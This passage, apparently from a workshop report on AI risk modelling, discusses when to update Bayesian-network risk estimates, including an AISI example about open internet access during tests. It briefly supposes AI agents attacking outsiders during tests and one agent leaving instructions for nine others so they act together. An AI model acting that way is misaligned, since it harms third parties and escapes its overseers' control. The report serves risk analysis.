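A network also goes out of date when one of its assumptions fails and nobody notices. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. The workshop report recommends reviewing the assumptions recorded for each number whenever new information may have invalidated them. With an entry such as "agents don't attack outsiders during tests; last checked on the previous generation of models", the team would have known what to recheck.

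Participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally preferred updates triggered by events to a fixed schedule alone. Possible triggers include the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, a new test result and the failure of an important assumption. Somebody needs access to incident reports, threat intelligence and records of how people use AI models to notice these events, and needs authority and money to act on them. Developers hold much of this information, and outside analysts may not be able to get it.

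Some events require a new diagram as well as new probabilities. A network that treats ten agents as independent cannot represent one agent leaving instructions for the other nine. Raising each agent's probability of an attack would not fix this, because the network would still treat the agents as independent. The analyst would need to add a node for whether the agents can communicate, with arrows to the behaviour of all ten, and ask the experts about each agent's behaviour again.
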